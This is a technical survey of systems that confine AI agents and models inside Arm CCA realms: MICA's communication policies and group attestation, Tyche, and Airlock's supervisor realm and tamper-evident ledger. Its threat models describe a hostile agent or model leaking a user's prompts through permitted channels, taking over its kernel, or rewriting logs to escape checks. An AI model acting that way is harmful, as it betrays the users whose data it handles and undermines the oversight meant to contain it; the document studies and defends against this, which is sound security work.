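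Al Sadi and colleagues include the non-strict option because strictness makes the companies' policies depend on each other. If the model's company wanted to split its model across two realms, every company that treated the model as strict would have to list the second realm and restart its own component with a new policy. That is unnecessary for a component that sends nothing confidential. In the running example, the model's company wants to protect its weights, which never leave the model's realm in normal use. The company may not care where the agent sends the answers, so its policy can leave the agent non-strict. The agent needs the stronger condition because it handles the user's prompts.

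Strictness also cannot control data after it reaches an approved gateway. The network service in the example could send the user's diagnosis to a stranger if the agent requested it and the service's own rules allowed it.

### What the Alloy model checks

Policies from several companies can combine in ways none of the companies expected. One company might use an ANY entry for convenience and open a path that another assumed was closed. To find such problems before deployment, Al Sadi and colleagues described the meaning of MICA's policies in Alloy, a logical language for modelling software designs. They represent peers and channels as sets and define the rules that every valid arrangement must follow, including what it means for a peer to be strict. A translator converts policy files into the same form.

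A company can then ask whether a set of policies is compatible, or whether a path could exist between a given component and the host. In the example pipeline, it could assert that every path from the model to the host goes through the network service. Alloy's analyzer would search for an arrangement that follows all the rules but breaks the assertion, and display it if it found one. This lets the companies correct their policies before the RMM terminates a realm.

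The search covers only arrangements up to a size that the user chooses. Alloy's documentation calls the analyzer a "refuter" rather than a "prover", because an assertion may still be false even if the search finds no counterexample. A search can easily cover a pipeline with three fixed components, but a policy with an unlimited ANY entry permits groups larger than any size the user might choose.

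The model also leaves out the firmware that enforces the policies. MICA adds 3,723 lines to the RMM, including the code that removes undeclared memory, compares policies and scrubs transfers. An error there could open a channel that the Alloy model shows as closed. Li and colleagues' proof of the early RMM does not cover this code. Outsiders can inspect the source code through links on the project's website, C3Infer.

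### Tyche's capabilities

The user's own software can also build the enclosure that confines an untrusted model. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Castes and colleagues, 2026) presents a small monitor that runs beneath all other software on a machine, including the cloud provider's hypervisor. Adrien Ghosn and Marios Kogias worked on both Tyche and MICA, and both systems aim to let components exchange data without trusting one another to keep it confidential.

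Tyche divides the machine into security domains, which can serve as sandboxes, enclaves or whole confidential virtual machines (CVMs). A domain's access to memory depends on its capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that the monitor issues. The holder of a capability can use it to create others with the same rights or fewer. To give another domain access to memory, the holder can either carve out a region, which removes its own access, or alias it, which lets both domains use it.

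The Tyche paper applies this to a user with private prompts, a company with a secret model, and a cloud provider that neither trusts.

1. The provider's hypervisor carves out memory for the user's CVM. It also shares a separate region with the CVM for network traffic.
2. The user's CVM creates a domain for the model inside its own memory. It carves out a private region for the model and aliases another that the two can share.
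3. The CVM seals the model's domain, which fixes its configuration. The domain's policy prevents it from sending or receiving capabilities afterwards.
4. The model's company checks an attestation report, which shows that neither the provider nor the user can access the model's private region. It then supplies the encrypted model, which the domain decrypts.
5. The user's CVM decrypts incoming prompts, passes them to the model through the shared region, and encrypts the answers before they leave.

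All the model's memory comes from the user's CVM, and the host cannot access any of it. The model can therefore send the prompts through memory only to the user's CVM. Ghosn and colleagues tested this arrangement with a small Llama model on an ordinary Intel processor and found it about 2% slower than running the model directly on Linux.

The user's CVM acts much like a gateway in MICA, but it also creates and configures the domain it confines. Tyche's boundaries depend on who created each domain and which capabilities it received. In MICA, no component is in charge of another. Each company uploads its own conditions, and the RMM checks whether they are compatible. This suits a pipeline whose companies each want to start and manage their own realm. Tyche also lets domains without a parent-child relationship attest each other and share private memory, so its pipelines do not have to be hierarchical.

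The systems also differ in how much they show a remote party about indirect connections. A Tyche report describes a domain's capabilities and those derived directly from them, but nothing further along the chain. This is enough for the user to see that the model's domain is confined. With a longer chain of domains, a verifier would have to combine several reports to work out the possible paths. MICA lets a company state its conditions on distant components in the policy, and the RMM checks them before opening the channels.

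In return, Tyche is more flexible after start-up. A parent can take back memory from a domain it created, and a domain can receive new capabilities after sealing if its policy permits. MICA's fixed policies rule out such changes to a running component's permissions.

Tyche's handling of interrupts partly resembles MICA's rules for transfers. A domain's policy determines which interrupts the domain handles itself, whether it is notified of interrupts from the domains below it, and which of its registers its parent may see or change while an interrupt is handled. Ghosn and colleagues do not explicitly address side channels, except that Tyche clears some processor state when execution moves between domains.

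Tyche needs no special enclave hardware, but the cloud provider would have to install it beneath the existing hypervisor. Its current version does not protect against someone who physically reads the machine's memory. MICA extends the RMM, firmware that every CCA machine already needs, so the provider would have to install the modified RMM and clients would have to accept its new measurement.

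## MICA's group attestation and its four test pipelines

In MICA, each company writes a communication policy for its own component, and the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) checks that the policies agree. The user in the running example has no component on the machine, so she writes no policy. Before sending any prompts, she needs to know which realms could receive them and where those realms could send them. MICA gives clients this information in a group attestation, a single signed report on every realm connected to the one they contact.

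### What a group report contains

*Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, 2026) describes the ordinary CCA report, which covers only the platform and the realm that requests it. The user could collect these reports from the agent, the model and the network service. She would then know what code each realm started from, but not whether the three were connected to one another or to a fourth realm she didn't know about.

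The report that a client obtains from MICA contains the ordinary report of each realm in the group, the realm's full policy, and whether each of its channels is active.

1. The client sends a random challenge to the gateway. The gateway asks the RMM for a group report and passes on the challenge, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
2. The RMM starts from the gateway's realm and follows its active channels to the realms at the other ends. It does the same from each of those realms until it finds no new ones.
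3. For each realm, the RMM adds the ordinary report and the policy, and marks the policy's channels as active or inactive.
4. The RMM hashes the collected contents and signs the hash. The contents themselves stay in plain text.
5. The gateway retrieves the report, in several pieces if it is large, and sends it to the client.

MICA adds only a hash of the policy to a realm's ordinary report. The hash is enough for a client that already has a copy of the policy, but a new client needs the plain text to see what the policy permits.

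Any realm in the group can request the report and will get the same contents. Only a gateway can send it to a remote client, because the other realms have no route out. A malicious gateway could withhold the report, in which case the client should send nothing. But it could not remove a realm from the report without invalidating the signature.

MICA leaves ordinary attestation unchanged, so each company can still check its own realm with existing tools. Unless the realm is a gateway, the company has to run this check before the realm uploads its policy, because afterwards the realm cannot contact the company directly. The company supplying the model could also deliver its weights before the upload. The model's realm would still have ordinary access to the host then, but it would hold only that company's own code and data.

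### What a client can conclude

Suppose the user receives a report on an agent, a model and a network service. She first checks that the platform's processor is genuine and that the RMM's measurement matches a version of MICA she accepts. The rest of the report depends on this check, because a standard RMM would not enforce the policies.

She then compares the network service's measurement with the value she expects, since that realm can communicate with the host. Last, she checks that the policies allow only the network service to use host-readable memory and that the model's only channel is to the agent. If so, her prompts can leave the group through shared memory only via the network service, and she knows what code that service started from.

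The other two measurements mainly tell her whether she is getting the agent and the model she was promised.

An attestation report describes the group at one moment, and other realms may join later. If every policy names its peers and treats them as strict, a verifier can work out the largest group that could ever form. A non-strict peer or an ANY entry, which admits unlisted components, leaves the group open. The verifier then has to consider what the policies would allow in future as well as which channels are active now.

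The user should send her prompts only after making these checks. If she sent them before the agent had uploaded its policy, she would be relying on the agent's code to keep them private, as in any other CVM. Nobody can change a policy after upload, so her check of it holds as long as the realm runs. A restarted component is a new realm and needs a new check.

Abdollahi and colleagues note in their threat model for Airlock that a valid report cannot prove that the agent is honest or that the software has not been compromised since it was measured. MICA's user does not need such proof for the agent or the model. She would want it for the network service, but the report gives her only a hash of that service's starting code and the policy that confines it.

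Earlier systems also attest groups of enclaves. PRIVÉ does so without revealing which device is which, PROVE lets several verifiers check the result without coordinating, and ZEKRA uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that programs followed permitted execution paths. Al Sadi and colleagues point out that all three treat a component as trustworthy once it passes attestation. MICA's report is designed for groups whose members may still try to leak data after passing attestation.

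### Four pipelines in emulation

Al Sadi and colleagues built four pipelines to test whether MICA's policies could describe realistic applications. In each, a network service is the only gateway. The arrows show the directions in which realms may send data through protected shared memory.

| Pipeline | Permitted channels |
|---|---|
| Agent behind a network service | agent ↔ network service |
| Agent with a local model | model ↔ agent ↔ network service |
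| Agent with a guardrail | model ↔ guardrail ↔ agent ↔ network service |
| Video moderation | network service → encoder → moderator → network service |

The pipelines ran on QEMU, which emulates a CCA machine in software. QEMU does not reproduce the timing of real hardware, so these tests show what the policies can express but not how fast the pipelines would run.

The emulated machine also had only 3 gigabytes of memory for the host and all the realms, so some realms with a lot of data used virtual disks instead of keeping their files in memory. A virtual disk needs memory that the host can read, which a confined realm should not have. Al Sadi and colleagues attribute the use of virtual disks to the emulator and describe the arrangement they intend for real hardware. For any realm that needed a disk, the test is weaker evidence that the program can run without access to the host.

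**An agent behind a network service.** The agent's realm may use only the region it shares with the network service. The network service may use that region and a second one through which it reaches the host's network device. In the first published version of this pipeline, the client program writes UDP packets into the protected region. The network service reads them, rebuilds them with the packet-handling library Scapy, and transmits them.

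An agent that tried to leak the user's prompts could still write them into the memory region it shares with the network service. The service's own rules would determine whether the prompts went any further. The agent could send them to the cloud provider through shared memory only by going through the service.

The network service can admit more clients through an ANY entry. Al Sadi and colleagues suggest that the same design could let many short-lived realms take turns using a device such as a graphics processor without each repeating the device's security set-up. Clients that do not trust one another would need separate regions, because any realm that can read a region can read all of it.

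**An agent with a local model** is the running example. The model's realm shares memory only with the agent, so the model company's code receives the prompts but cannot send them directly to the company.

A leaking model could still put the prompts into its answers, which the agent reads and acts on. If the model proposed a web search for the user's diagnosis, the agent might pass the request to the network service, and the diagnosis would leave by the permitted route. MICA guarantees that the data passes through the agent and the network service on the way out, but to stop the leak, one of them would have to recognise that the search was improper.

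**An agent with a guardrail.** The guardrail, a program that checks a model's inputs and outputs, runs in its own realm between the agent and the model. The agent may communicate with the guardrail and the network service, and the model only with the guardrail. Every prompt to the model and every answer to the agent must therefore pass through the guardrail.

Developers often put such a check in the agent's own code, where a bug or a hostile library could skip it. In MICA, the agent cannot use shared memory to skip the check, because no memory region is accessible to both the agent and the model. Encryption between the realms would keep outsiders from reading the messages, but the agent and the model could still open another connection that avoided the guardrail.

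The guardrail could remove the diagnosis from a prompt before it reached the model, or block an answer that contained a suspicious search. It could not protect data that the agent already holds, because the agent has its own channel to the network service. A leaking guardrail would receive every prompt and answer but could send them only to the model or the agent. A guardrail that failed to filter would leave the user about as well protected as in the pipeline without one.

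**One-way video moderation.** The network service receives encrypted video, decrypts it and writes it to a region the encoder can read. The encoder processes the video with ffmpeg and passes it to the moderator. The moderator runs NudeNet, a nudity detector, and writes its output for the network service to encrypt and store. Each component may read only from the one before it and write only to the one after it.

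A compromised encoder would have access to the whole unencrypted video, but it could send data only to the moderator. It could not receive the moderator's verdict, because there is no channel from the moderator back to the encoder. The moderator could hide parts of the video in its output, but that output goes to the network service, which encrypts it. As long as only the user holds the key to the stored result, neither the encoder's company nor the moderator's could use the hidden data.

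MICA confines the video moderation pipeline more tightly than it confines the agents. The pipeline has a fixed order and a fixed destination, so the network service makes few decisions. Agents choose their destinations as they work and exchange messages in both directions.

### What MICA costs

Al Sadi and colleagues measured speed separately on the OpenCCA prototype, which only approximates the timing of real CCA hardware. Each protected channel in these tests held 256 kilobytes.

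| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Code added to the RMM | 3,723 lines, or 7% |
| Time to boot a realm | 2% to 4% longer |
| Time to upload and check a policy | about 1.5 seconds |
| Time to produce a group report for two realms | 246 milliseconds |
| Time to produce a group report for three realms | 598 milliseconds |
| Time to deliver a message, compared with encrypted exchange | 2.5 to 14.5 times shorter |

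The 7% implies an RMM of about 53,000 lines, while the CAEC paper counts about 29,000, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable. The number of added lines better shows how much new firmware clients must trust. MICA also adds 537 lines to the host's kernel, 219 to QEMU and 1,786 to the kernel inside each realm. Nobody has to trust the additions on the host. The additions inside a realm matter for confidentiality only if the realm is a gateway.

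After set-up, the RMM does extra work only when a realm hands execution to the host, because it must then look up the policy's rule for that transfer. Al Sadi and colleagues expect this overhead to stay small, since the RMM already handles every such transfer and the policy data is compact.

Attestation time grows faster than the number of realms. Three realms take 598 milliseconds, whereas proportional growth would give 369. Some of the work does grow proportionally, because the RMM adds one ordinary report and one policy for each realm. But the RMM also has to find which realms are connected, by scanning its table of all shared pages and the realms that map them. Each new realm adds pages to look up and makes the table longer, so the scanning time grows roughly with the square of the number of shared pages.

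Two measurements are too few to predict how long a large group would take. A wait of about this length at the start of a session should be tolerable for the test pipelines, which have at most four realms. A pipeline with dozens of tools in separate realms, or with much larger regions, would probably need a faster way to search the table.

### Which code the user must still trust

MICA's central claim is that it separates confidentiality from trust in the code that handles the data. Al Sadi and colleagues derive this from two conditions they call necessary and sufficient. Outsiders must not be able to access a component's private memory, and every path between components must be explicitly defined, restricted and attested.

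The claim largely holds for the agent and the model. The user does not have to inspect the agent's libraries, its operating system or the scripts it writes at runtime, because none of them can create a new path through memory.

The two conditions are not quite enough to guarantee confidentiality. Suppose the agent sends the diagnosis to the network service as a web search, and the service forwards it. The search company then has the diagnosis, even though nobody has accessed private memory and the data has used only defined, restricted and attested paths. MICA controls the paths data can take but not the content sent along them, so confidentiality also depends on what the gateway allows through.

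In their analysis of the pipelines, Al Sadi and colleagues include the gateway in the trusted computing base (TCB). A comparison table in the first version of their paper omits it and lists only the enclave platform. c3infer's *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, the project page for MICA and CAEC, makes a more modest claim, describing systems whose confidentiality does not rely "only" on a small TCB.

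MICA's policies establish that the network service may share memory with the host. They leave everything else to the service, including the gateway's destinations. The service can keep a list of approved addresses, but if the list includes a search engine, every query to that search engine gets through.

Developers of agents that run without enclaves have the same difficulty. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, comes with a network proxy that allows or blocks connections based on the requested hostname and does not inspect the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of the documentation that allowing broad domains may let data out. A gateway could read the messages themselves, but the agent would have to hand them over unencrypted, and the gateway would need a way to judge them. It could use the label systems that developers build into an agent's software, but these have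 to track data through a language model, which is difficult.

Al Sadi and colleagues reply that a small, measured gateway is much easier to trust than an agent. An agent's code is complex, changes as it runs and is hard to measure meaningfully. A network service does one job, and its code can stay the same while the agent and the model change every week. Someone could review it once, publish its hash and let many pipelines use it. They estimate that MICA reduces the application code users must trust by a factor of roughly two to three.

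That factor is modest, and about what one would get by counting realms, since only one of the two or three realms in a pipeline now needs to be trusted. The network service in the tests is still a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. A purpose-built gateway could be far smaller, but the tests did not include one.

In *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB*, two of MICA's authors, Ghosn and Kogias, argue against relying on a small TCB and call the pursuit of one "a wild goose chase". They observe that even a short program pulls in libraries, which pull in others, and that no recent work has formally verified all the code inside an enclave. They also cite the Ahoi attacks, in which a hostile host sends an enclave false notifications. These attacks worked against both full virtual machines and systems designed to keep the trusted code small.

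Ghosn and Kogias conclude that code size hardly matters for a module that cannot interact with untrusted software. They would remove that ability from most modules and give network and storage access to a few trusted ones. MICA's agent and model fit the description of an isolated module well. The gateway is the exception because it communicates with both the host and a possibly hostile agent. The old reasons to keep code short and review it carefully therefore still apply to the gateway, though even short code can fail.

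The reply is strongest against a component that tries to send data to an address it should not use. A gateway can refuse an unknown address with a few lines of code that an auditor can read in an afternoon. The reply is much weaker against improper use of an address that the user has approved. Even a thoroughly audited gateway with no bugs would forward the diagnosis if its rules allowed searches.

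The first published version of the test gateway mostly moves packets. Al Sadi and colleagues suggest that it could also filter traffic, limit its rate or send it through a tunnel. A working agent also opens files and uses passwords and keys, so the gateway would have to apply the user's rules to those as well.

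## Airlock's second enclave for an agent's network and files

Airlock is a gateway that applies a user's rules to an agent's files, network connections and credentials. Abdollahi and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft, published the design in November 2026. Airlock runs the agent in one realm and the software that checks the agent's requests in another. MICA's policies connect the two realms and close the agent's other memory channels.

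Airlock requires less trust in the agent than MICA, which still assumes that components do their advertised jobs. In Airlock's threat model, an attacker may control the agent from the start and then take over the operating system of the realm around it. The host may also be hostile and help the agent. The user must trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the checking realm, which Abdollahi and colleagues call the Airlock realm.

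### OpenShell and its supervisor

Most of Airlock's checking software comes from OpenShell, an open-source NVIDIA program that runs agents in restricted sandboxes. Barkley (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that NVIDIA is donating the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared cloud software.

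OpenShell denies access by default, and NVIDIA recommends granting only the permissions that the declared task needs. OpenShell's policies cover files, network connections, processes and calls to models. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the file and process rules can't change once a sandbox exists, but the network and model rules can change while the agent runs.

Four pieces of OpenShell matter for Airlock:

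- The **control service** starts agents, takes policies and credentials from the user, and carries messages between the user and the agent. NVIDIA calls it the gateway, but it is not a gateway in MICA's sense.
- The **supervisor** checks the agent's outgoing connections against the policy, adds credentials and opens the real connections.
- The **sandbox** holds the agent and a small program called the broker. The broker intercepts the agent's network calls and forwards them to the supervisor. It also uses Landlock, a Linux feature, to limit which files the agent can open.
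- The **compute driver** sets up the sandbox and the supervisor, and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

NVIDIA (2026) also lists a policy prover, which checks whether a policy stays within limits the organisation sets. Progent compares policies similarly.

### Why the supervisor gets its own realm

The supervisor can protect the user only if the agent cannot alter it. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design that ran the supervisor inside every sandbox workload. NVIDIA has since separated the supervisor from the workload, and a typical installation puts them in different containers.

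Containers on one machine share an operating system kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel would also control the supervisor. It could then change the rules, read the credentials and edit the logs. Putting both in one confidential virtual machine would keep the host out, but they would still share a kernel. Two ordinary virtual machines would separate the agent from the supervisor, but the user would have to trust the host to keep them apart.

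Airlock therefore uses two realms. The agent's realm holds the sandbox, which contains the agent's tools, any subagents and the program that calls the model. The Airlock realm holds the supervisor, the control service and the compute driver. Agents such as OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex can run in the sandbox without modification.

Two parts of OpenShell remain on the agent's side: the broker and a small launcher that creates the sandbox at the compute driver's request. Airlock treats both as potentially hostile. The supervisor and the driver open connections to them but accept none from them. A compromised broker could send made-up requests, but the supervisor would check each one like any other.

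### One peer for the agent's realm

The agent's realm must be able to reach the outside only through the supervisor. Airlock uses MICA's communication policies for this. Each realm's policy identifies the other by its initial measurement, and the agent's policy lists the Airlock realm as its only peer. Both policies also mark the agent's realm as restricted, so it may not share memory with the host.

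Once the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) has accepted both policies, the two realms have exclusive use of a protected region, which is 32 megabytes in the prototype. The restrictions then hold even if an attacker takes full control of the agent's kernel.

The agent's realm gets its policy in its kernel's start-up command, which the initial measurement covers. The user gives the Airlock realm its policy after that realm has started, so its initial measurement does not depend on the agent's.

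A remote party can learn from the Airlock realm's attestation report which software that realm started from, which agent realm it is paired with, and that the agent realm shares memory with nothing else. The report does not list the websites and files the agent may use. Those rules belong to OpenShell, and the Airlock realm records them separately in a ledger.

### A web request

Suppose the user asks the agent to fetch a lab report from her clinic's website, which requires an access token. Her policy lets the agent read from the clinic's address.

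1. Before the agent starts, OpenShell gives it a placeholder that stands for the token. The real token stays in the Airlock realm.
2. The agent tries to connect to the clinic. The broker intercepts the call and sends it to the supervisor through the protected shared memory.
3. The supervisor checks the destination and the HTTP method, which separates requests that read from requests that submit data. If the policy does not allow the request, the supervisor refuses it.
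4. A proxy in the Airlock realm holds the approved connection while the ledger sends a record of it to a service outside the machine. The proxy opens the connection once that service has stored the record.
5. The supervisor puts the real token in place of the placeholder and sends the request through the Airlock realm's own network interface.
6. The clinic's reply returns through the supervisor, and the agent receives the report without ever holding the token.

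The supervisor needs the unencrypted text of the request to find the placeholder. NVIDIA's *Providers*, the credentials section of the OpenShell documentation, explains that the policy must set the proxy to decrypt traffic for that service. Otherwise the proxy forwards the encrypted stream unchanged, and the clinic receives a placeholder it can't use.

The proxy replaces placeholders with credentials in request headers, URL paths and query values. It leaves request bodies, cookies and responses unchanged, so this method does not work for a service that expects a password in the request body. If the proxy finds a placeholder that it cannot match to a credential, it rejects the request.

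Because the token stays outside the agent's realm, an agent that got past other defences and found another route to the network would still have no credentials to use there. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a service might accidentally reveal a credential in its reply, and suggest reducing this risk with credentials that work only with a particular connection or private key.

The agent can still use the token through the supervisor for anything the policy allows. If the policy lets the agent delete records at the clinic as well as read them, the placeholder does not prevent a deletion.

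### A file write

The agent now saves a summary of the laboratory report. The agent's realm has no disk of its own. The Airlock realm controls the storage and provides the agent's entire file system, including the operating system's files.

File data travels through protected memory, so the agent's realm does not need the host-readable virtual disks that some realms used in MICA's emulated pipelines.

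1. The agent asks to open a new file for writing. The Landlock rules inside the sandbox provide a first check.
2. The kernel in the agent's realm passes the request to a file service in the Airlock realm. The service resolves the path and refuses any that leads outside the directory reserved for the agent's realm.
3. A policy engine next to the file service decides whether the agent may open the file and whether it may read or write. That decision holds for as long as the file stays open.
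4. The agent writes the summary. Its kernel usually keeps the new data in memory for a while and sends it to the file service later, in larger batches.
5. The file service stores the data and queues a record for the ledger. It does not wait for the outside service to confirm the record.

The policy engine applies several layers of rules, and a request must satisfy every layer that covers its sender. Some layers come with the Airlock realm and apply before the agent's realm boots. The user's policy adds more layers, which can only reduce what the first ones allow. The same policy produces the Landlock rules, so the user writes it only once.

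If an attacker took over the agent's kernel, Landlock would no longer protect anything, but the policy engine would still check every request. The engine also covers the broker and the launcher, which Landlock cannot. However, it relies on the realm's own kernel to identify which user inside the realm made a request, so its protection is strongest for rules that apply to the whole realm.

Arm CCA protects memory but not storage, so someone with access to the disk might read the data, alter it or restore an older copy. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore connected Airlock to ShieldFS, which encrypts stored data and registers each saved state with an outside service so that old copies can be detected. On the test board, ShieldFS alone cut the speed of large direct reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second. The board does all its encryption in software, so newer processors should be much faster.

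### Signals that bypass the host

Shared memory alone does not notify the other realm that a message has arrived. Virtual machines normally notify each other through the host, but a hostile host could watch, forge or drop the notifications. Each notification would also require two extra trips between the realms and the host.

Airlock adds a way for realms to signal each other through the RMM. The agent's realm writes a request into shared memory, then calls the RMM, which raises an interrupt in the Airlock realm. The RMM delivers the interrupt immediately if the Airlock realm is running on another core, and otherwise when the host next schedules that realm.

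On Arm, the host normally places virtual interrupts in a small set of processor registers, and the RMM checks them before a realm runs. Airlock's RMM reserves one of these registers for its own signals and reports one fewer to the host. The RMM clears the reserved register whenever control returns to the host. The host can still delay a signal by not running the receiving realm, and on current designs it may detect that a signal is in transit, but it cannot see the RMM's record of which interrupt it was.

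MICA's policies also govern these signals. Each policy lists the interrupts that a realm may receive from its peer, and the RMM allows a signal only if both policies declare the same link. The RMM rejects any attempt by the host to inject a listed interrupt.

In 50,000 exchanges on the OpenCCA prototype, a signal and its reply took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 through the host. The difference matters for small requests, where the notification can take longer than copying the data.

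### A ledger that outlives the realm

The agent cannot access logs inside the Airlock realm, but an attacker who later broke into that realm could rewrite them. Airlock therefore sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries and never changes or removes old ones.

The records cover the policies Airlock loads, its decisions on file requests, the connections the agent asks for, and the traffic that leaves the realm. OpenShell's network rules can change during a run, so the ledger stores a hash of every version. An auditor can then match each decision to the policy that applied at the time. To save space, the ledger combines reads and writes into one record for each open file, but it records every creation, renaming and deletion separately.

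Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so a change to an old record would break the chain. Every two seconds by default, Airlock computes a single hash covering all the new records and sends it to Azure with as many of those records as fit into 8 kilobytes. If the agent does nothing, Airlock still adds a record every ten seconds, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped working.

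The chain shows that nobody changed the records after Azure stored them, but it does not show which software wrote them. Airlock ties the chain to attestation as follows.

1. The Airlock realm has a private key for writing to Azure. When the realm starts, it puts two hashes into its attestation report: one of the key's certificate and one of an identifier for that particular start-up.
2. The report becomes the first record in the chain.
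3. Every later entry names the same start-up, and Azure accepts it only if the writer has the key.
4. An auditor checks the report, compares its two hashes with the key and the start-up named in the entries, and then recomputes the hashes of the records.

In step 4, the auditor would notice if someone had copied a genuine report to the top of a false chain, because the false entries would use a different key or refer to a different start-up. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could use this evidence to confirm that a request came from an agent under a known policy.

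If an attacker took over the Airlock realm, the entries already in Azure would survive. Entries for the last few seconds of file operations, unencrypted web requests and address lookups might be missing. Entries for new HTTPS connections would be there, because Airlock opens each connection only after Azure has stored its entry. After the takeover, nobody could rely on new entries or on Airlock's other protections.

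When a batch is too large for all its records to fit, Azure keeps the shared hash and a count of the records left out, but their contents exist only in the Airlock realm, where an attacker could delete them. The ledger also omits incoming traffic and what the agent computes, so it provides good evidence of where an agent connected but much weaker evidence of why.

Wang and colleagues found few agent systems with tamper-evident records or attestation. Airlock offers both, but the user must trust Microsoft's service to keep the entries and show auditors a current copy.

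### What the second realm costs

Abdollahi and colleagues measured network and file operations separately before testing whole agents. They gave each setup three virtual processors and 3 gigabytes of memory. In the Airlock setup, the agent's realm had two of the processors and the Airlock realm had one. The baseline ran everything in a single realm with all three.

For a 64-byte message, a round trip between the agent's realm and the Airlock realm took 30.9 microseconds, slightly less than the 35.3 microseconds between two processes in one realm. For a 256-kilobyte message, the round trip took 374.5 microseconds between realms and 171.8 within one realm. Airlock's sockets carried between 4.1 and 13.5 gigabits per second, 51% to 70% less than the baseline.

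The loss of bandwidth is less serious for web traffic on this board because the network port handles only 2.5 gigabits per second, and even Airlock's slowest result exceeds that. The loss would be more noticeable with a faster port or heavy traffic between programs in the two realms.

File access slowed less in most cases:

| File operation | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Reads from the agent's own memory cache | within 1% |
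| Direct reads from disk | 3% to 6% lower throughput |
| Direct writes of 1 megabyte | 10% lower throughput |
| Direct writes of 4 kilobytes | 13% lower throughput, 14% longer delay |
| Synchronised writes of 4 kilobytes | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |

A synchronised write makes the program wait until the data is on disk. In Airlock, the program must also wait for the data to cross to the other realm and for the reply to come back. The paper's abstract gives the loss of file performance as under 15%, but that figure excludes synchronised writes. Databases use these writes heavily, so an agent that works with a local database could slow down by more than that.

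To test whole agents, Abdollahi and colleagues chose 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark for personal agents, and ran each one six times in each arrangement. The agent was OpenClaw, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as its model. In the baseline, the agent and unmodified OpenShell shared one realm. The table gives mean times per task without the ledger. Local time excludes time spent on the model's answers and on remote tools such as web search.

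| Type of task | Total, baseline | Total, Airlock | Local, baseline | Local, Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 66.7 s | 64.3 s | 15.3 s | 16.5 s |
| Memory and computation | 86.0 s | 95.8 s | 14.7 s | 19.6 s |
| Network | 104.3 s | 114.1 s | 16.5 s | 25.9 s |
| All | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |

Airlock added 33% to the local time but only 7% to the total, because the agent spent most of each task waiting for the model. With a faster model, Airlock would take up a larger share of the total time.

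Some of the differences come from chance, because the model does not take the same steps in every run. With Airlock, it happened to take fewer steps on the disk tasks, which is why they finished sooner, and more on the network tasks. Local time per step is a fairer measure, and it rose by 28% overall, from 1.54 to 1.97 seconds.

The ledger raised the mean total time to 95.0 seconds, about 11% above the baseline. Nearly all of the increase came from the wait before each new HTTPS connection, which averaged 259 milliseconds. Each task opened an average of 14.6 such connections, mostly to call the model. File records took only 0.07 seconds per task.

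These tests support the claim that Airlock is fast enough for ordinary agent work, at least when the model is slow. They did not measure whether the agent's answers were correct, so they do not show whether Airlock made any task fail or turn out worse. They measured only the overhead of adding a second realm, because the baseline already ran in a realm. The argument that Airlock would contain a hostile agent is based on its design and the paper's security analysis, not on tests with attacks.

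The agent reached GPT-6.1 Sol over OpenAI's public interface, so the prompts left the machine and OpenAI could read them. Airlock can ensure that an agent calls only an approved model service, but it cannot confine the service itself. The user in the running example would need a model in its own realm, as in MICA's second test pipeline. Abdollahi and colleagues did not test Airlock with that setup.

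### The limits of a larger gateway

Al Sadi and colleagues defended MICA's trust in gateways partly by arguing that a gateway can be small. The Airlock realm is also a gateway, but it does a lot. It contains its own Linux kernel, OpenShell's existing code and about 8,800 lines written for Airlock. The signalling adds another 629 lines to the RMM. All of this code must correctly handle requests from a potentially hostile agent. A mistake in the file service or the supervisor could undo the hardware's protections even if the hardware works correctly.

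The extra code gives the user much finer control. MICA's test gateway mostly moved packets, while Airlock can let an agent read from a web address, block it from submitting data there, and keep the password hidden from the agent.

Airlock's guarantees do not cover misuse of permitted services, physical attacks, or remaining timing and covert channels. The first exclusion matters most for the user with the diagnosis, because if her policy permits a search engine, Airlock does not check whether a query reveals too much. For this reason, Abdollahi and colleagues describe label systems such as CaMeL and Fides as complementary to Airlock. Those systems would have to run where the agent could not tamper with them, and the paper does not test a combination. Manuel Costa, who led the work on Fides, also co-wrote the Airlock paper.

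NVIDIA has proposed moving enforcement off the main processor. Its Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September, pairs OpenShell with security software called Sentry (NVIDIA, 2026). Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a separate network processor that the host's software does not control. In NVIDIA's (2026) design, the BlueField-4 sits on the machine's only path to the model, where it can decrypt the agent's traffic and check it against a policy.

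Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that such a processor could one day take over the Airlock realm's work. It would have to attest itself, protect the data passing between it and the agent's realm, and prove that its policy applies to that realm. Sentry also inspects the agent's memory from outside for signs of attack or misbehaviour. This inspection would not carry over directly, because CCA prevents a device from reading a realm's private memory unless the realm has accepted the device.

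## What the guarantees require of hardware and firmware

A client who accepts a report from MICA or Airlock relies on the processor, its firmware and the keys that sign the report. No communication policy can make up for a failure in any of them. Firmware matters especially on Arm, where only the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) isolates realms from one another. Arm chose this design to keep the hardware simple. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that, as a result, CCA's security depends on the firmware having no serious mistakes.

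### What the proofs covered

Li and colleagues proved that an early prototype of the firmware keeps a realm's private data from the host. They wrote the proof in Coq, which checks each step mechanically. The proof compares the real machine with an idealised one in which every realm has its own memory and processor registers that no other software can access. It shows that a program reading memory or a register gets the same data on both machines. Since the host can't read a realm's private data on the idealised machine, it can't do so on the real one either.

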